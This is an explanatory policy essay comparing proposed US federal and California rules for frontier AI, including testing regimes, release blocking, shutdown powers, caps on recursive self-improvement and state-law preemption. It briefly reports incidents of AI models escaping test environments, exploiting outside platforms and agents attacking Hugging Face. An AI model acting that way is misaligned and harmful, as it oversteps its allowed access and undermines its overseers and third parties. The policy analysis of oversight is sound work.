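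Three bills on frontier models are under discussion in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, and Trahan published a revised version in November. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

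Senate negotiators were also working privately on a draft in September. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | Independent testers, from training onward | The state, by ordering an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Senate draft | Disputed among the negotiators | The federal government, though the company may challenge the decision in court |
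| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators, who need no license | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent evaluators assigned to the developer | The new regulator, by corrective order or by blocking the model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The new regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary, by blocking a release or by emergency order |

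Any federal bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control of Congress that month. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation in September, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Only the SAFE AI Act currently has sponsors from both parties.

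### Setting the safety standard

SB 53 lets Alder, the invented large developer, write its own capability thresholds. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state instead set baseline standards for all AI companies to follow. If legislators take "all" literally, the standards would also cover Birch and Cedar, the invented companies that most or all of SB 53's duties don't apply to.

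Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and his office now cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. This gives some support to the view that he was waiting for evidence. He is also proposing the stricter rules just before he leaves office, so his successor will have to overcome the companies' resistance to them.

The SAFE AI Act would also require models to meet standards set by the government. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator could examine a developer's safety work but would have no common minimum to compare it with.

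Senate negotiators were considering a third approach, a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Four days later, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

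A duty of care would let the developer judge first whether its precautions are reasonable. Suppose tests show that Alder's model helps novices with most of the work of making a known virus. Under a fixed standard, a regulator could compare the test results with a limit that applies to every developer. Under a duty of care, Alder could argue that its filters were a reasonable precaution, and the government would have to explain why they were not. A duty of care is easier to apply to new kinds of attack than a fixed standard because it would not need rewriting. It is also less predictable, which was Governor Hochul's complaint about the "unreasonable risk" test in the first RAISE Act.

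A fixed standard would require officials to decide how much risk is acceptable, which developers have avoided doing. If officials required only that risks be "adequately" controlled, developers would still largely decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Testing, and choosing the testers

California's recommendations call for independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. This would go much further than the yearly Illinois audit, which checks only legal compliance.

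The proposals differ on who should do the testing and verification. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organizations, which California has begun to recognize under SB 813. Stan reported in September that the dispute in the Senate talks was about who would run the tests. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable cyberattacks or help with biological or nuclear weapons.

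Government testers aren't paid by the developers they test, and those at the national laboratories can check a model's answers against classified information about weapons. But the government has to hire enough testers, and the EU's AI Office started enforcement with a small team. Private testing organizations might grow faster, but a developer that can choose among them will be tempted to choose a lenient one.

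Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act addresses this problem by having evaluators assigned to developers. Assignment was one of the changes that made pollution auditors more honest in the Gujarat experiment, though it might achieve less without the others.

The bill Anthropic circulated was more permissive because it would not require evaluators to be licensed. In November, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff had already called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. He argued that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and had failed.

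The White House has started to press for outside checks without a new statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force set a deadline of December 31 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. This demand goes well beyond the voluntary review in the June order. They describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as in effect a formal version of the administration's current approach. A future president could drop the demand overnight, without the act of Congress needed to repeal a statutory duty.

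### How the government would block a release

In the Senate draft, the government would act first and a court would review its decision afterwards. Negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so several steps remained open. From what Rozen and Reuters describe, the procedure might work like this:

1. The commerce secretary asks a developer to prove that it is taking reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm.
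2. If officials deem the model unsafe, the government blocks its release. Negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have, and had not made public what evidence it would need.
3. The company may challenge the decision in federal court. No deadline for the court's ruling has been made public either.

When courts review an agency's decision, they usually ask whether the agency had reasonable grounds for it. That standard is easier for the government to meet than proving its case from the beginning. A full case can take months, but a company can ask a judge to suspend the order in the meantime.

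Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October. The model would therefore stay available while the judge considered the evidence.

Suppose officials learn on March 1 that Alder's next model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Alder plans to release it on March 10, and a judge needs until March 31 to decide. Under the Senate draft, the government could block the release on March 1. If the judge then ruled for Alder, the company would lose 21 days of sales. Under Anthropic's bill, the public could use the model for those 21 days, even if the judge then ruled for the government. If Alder published the weights on March 10, the ruling would come too late to recover them.

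Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day or two, which would narrow this difference. The requirement that the risk be "imminent" is harder to overcome. If no known group is trying to make the virus, Alder could argue that the risk is catastrophic but not imminent. Officials might be able to satisfy the court only after discovering a plot, and plotters who use a downloaded model are hard to detect.

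Anthropic's experience with the Commerce Department's export order in June gives it a reason to want a demanding test. Requiring officials to present evidence to a judge protects developers from orders based on rumor or dislike. But safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress.

A statute could draw on each design by letting the government block a release at once, but making the order expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. To get an extension, officials would have to show a substantial risk of catastrophe, but not that an attack was imminent. This would limit the delay from a mistaken order to two weeks and still stop a dangerous release in time.

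The MONITOR Act would go further than either design by requiring approval before every release of an advanced model. A model could not go on sale without approval, so the government would not have to discover a problem and act on it. Regulatory delays would also fall on the developer, since even a safe model would have to wait 60 days if approval took that long.

Public accounts of the Senate draft and the MONITOR Act focus on release, so it is less clear what either would do about a model already in use. A power limited to new releases would not have applied to Fable 5, which was already on sale when the government intervened.

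### Shutdowns, incidents and lawsuits

California's recommendations for models in use would require companies to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would also have required a way to shut models down, and Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that he had revived part of that bill.

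A California order to disable a model could affect users far outside the state. A company that serves the whole world from one system may have no quick way to disable a model only for Californians, just as Anthropic had no quick way to exclude foreigners in June. The order would do little about downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Members of Congress proposed similar powers after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A House bill unveiled on July 23 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's revision provides for corrective orders, which could require a developer to fix its test environment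 without restricting the rest of its business. For many incidents, such an order would be more useful than a shutdown. After the false tip in Philadelphia, for example, Claude's internet access needed better limits, but disabling Claude for millions of users was unnecessary.

The SAFE AI Act includes a narrower emergency power, for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Jacobs, quoted in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would also impose civil penalties and require incident reports. California is seeking to expand incident reporting too, which could then cover the hacking incidents that SB 53 probably does not.

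Some sponsors also want to make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. The SAFE AI Act would hold a developer liable for unintended actions its model takes against third parties. Hugging Face might have been able to use such a rule if the attack on it had happened after the act took effect. A House Democrat has separately drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability leaves the release decision with the developer but makes a bad decision more expensive, at least up to the value of what the company owns.

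### Limiting training and self-improvement

Newsom's recommendations would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, but only once automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. Supporters have described this power inconsistently. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the recommendations for including a ban, Newsroom America reports, while AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes the published text: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

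The campaign wants a cap now because it fears the danger will become clear too late. A cap imposed today would have to be based on forecasts, and it could stop research that makes models safer as well as research that makes them more capable. Waiting for a trigger makes sense only if officials can tell when developers have reached it, and SB 53 does not require developers to include that information in their quarterly summaries. The recommendations also include transparency into automated research, and the reserve power would be of little use without it.

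Campaigners also want Newsom to call a special session of the legislature before he leaves office, partly because laws passed in one could take effect sooner. An ordinary California bill signed in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, while a law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. Legislators can make an ordinary bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

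The SAFE AI Act would give a similar power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The center could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and keep specified levels of meaningful human oversight. A limit on inputs might bar a company from more than doubling its training compute in a year. Officials could check compliance using chip and electricity records, but a company could still make progress within the limit by improving its algorithms. A limit on capabilities would target the danger more directly, but it needs an agreed measure, and OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about perplexity. An oversight rule might require a person to approve each new training run. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the act would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research.

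Amodei's more limited proposal would let the government block risky training and require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Both approaches would cover decisions that current state laws barely address, but the SAFE AI Act may do so too late. Although its emergency power would apply almost immediately, most of its measures would begin 18 months after enactment, which would be August 1, 2028 if the president signed it on February 1, 2027. If Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is even roughly right, the regulator would gain power over the pace of research after automated researchers had surpassed human teams. Congress could shorten the wait for duties that need no new technical standard, such as reporting how much research a company has automated.

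### How a federal law could return decisions to developers

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Both are called preemption. Preemption can increase public control if the federal rule is stricter than the state rules it replaces, but it returns decisions to developers if Congress removes state rules and puts little in their place.

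President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. It also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked for a proposal that Congress could pass. The order cannot preempt state laws by itself. SB 53 took effect three weeks after it was signed and remains in force.

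In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The draft would also write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

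If Congress froze all three state frontier laws from January 1, 2027 to January 1, 2030 without replacing their duties, Alder could stop following its published framework without risking a state penalty. It would no longer have to tell California about stolen weights that led to a death, and the first Illinois audit, due in 2028, could not begin before 2030. Most of the decisions now under a disclosure duty would become free choices again, even though Congress would not have voted on whether developers should make them.

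A federal law can return decisions to developers even when it gives the government strong new powers. The Senate draft would have blocked states from enforcing their laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. In exchange, it would have let the federal government block unsafe models. But if the final text had not required developers to publish their safety frameworks, Alder could have kept its biological weapons threshold secret, and outsiders would have had to trust federal officials to ask the right questions.

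Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. After criticism, the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A clause about "AI safety" could remove chatbot rules for children, a risk that listing particular duties could avoid.

Sponsors have since moved away from preemption. Obernolte and Franklin promised uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules in their summary of the FRONTIER Act when they introduced it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wants states to be able to add safeguards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they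 are still talking.

Companies can fairly object that a federal floor still leaves them with as many as fifty sets of stricter state rules. So far this has been less of a problem in practice, because New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53. It would become more serious if California adopted its new recommendations and other states wrote different testing standards.

### Objections and replies

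David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Capture can mean that a large company helps write rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A requirement that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $20 billion, but 20% if it is $100 million. Franklin defends the original FRONTIER Act on the grounds that it covers only the handful of companies developing the most advanced models and varies their duties by size. The objection applies more strongly to California, which wants baseline standards for every AI developer. California could address it by basing the standards on what a model can do, so that a small company with a weak model could comply easily.

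Large companies can also capture the regulator, for example by offering its staff better-paid jobs. But the companies already set their own thresholds and judge their own results. The political scientist Rob Reich, who advised California, said that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models. A regulator that sometimes gives in to companies would still add a check that does not exist now, unless its approval misled the public into trusting an unsafe model or gave the developer a defense in court.

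Political misuse seems a more serious danger. An official who can shut down a model in an emergency could threaten a company whose chatbot criticizes the government, or whose executives support the other party. The threat alone might work, since the company could change its product before any judge heard about it. Supporters of the SAFE AI Act promise due process, and the Senate draft offers review in federal court. Those safeguards work much better if officials must give written reasons and their orders soon expire. Limiting officials to specified dangers, such as weapons or loss of control, would also make a political motive easier to expose.

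Besides any lost sales, a 60-day wait for every American release would cut the lead of the best American models on the market over China's GLM-5.3, now four months, by about half, and users might turn to Chinese models with fewer safeguards. But developers could continue their research during the wait, so their lead in unreleased models need not shrink. Maloy replies that companies building the most powerful models should show they have "done their homework" before the models are widely used. That argument is easier to accept for a two-week test than for an approval with no deadline.

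Speech rights could limit some of these proposals too. Developers could argue that publishing weights is a form of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of orders that prevent publication. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A government could use similar reasoning to defend a ban on releasing a model that helps make weapons.

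Laws that require companies to report may not survive a court challenge. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the social media company X was likely to win its challenge to parts of a state law that required it to report how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A report on whether a model can break into a computer is more factual and should be easier to defend. Legislators could reduce the risk further by requiring companies to report test results and incidents, but not which political opinions a chatbot may express.
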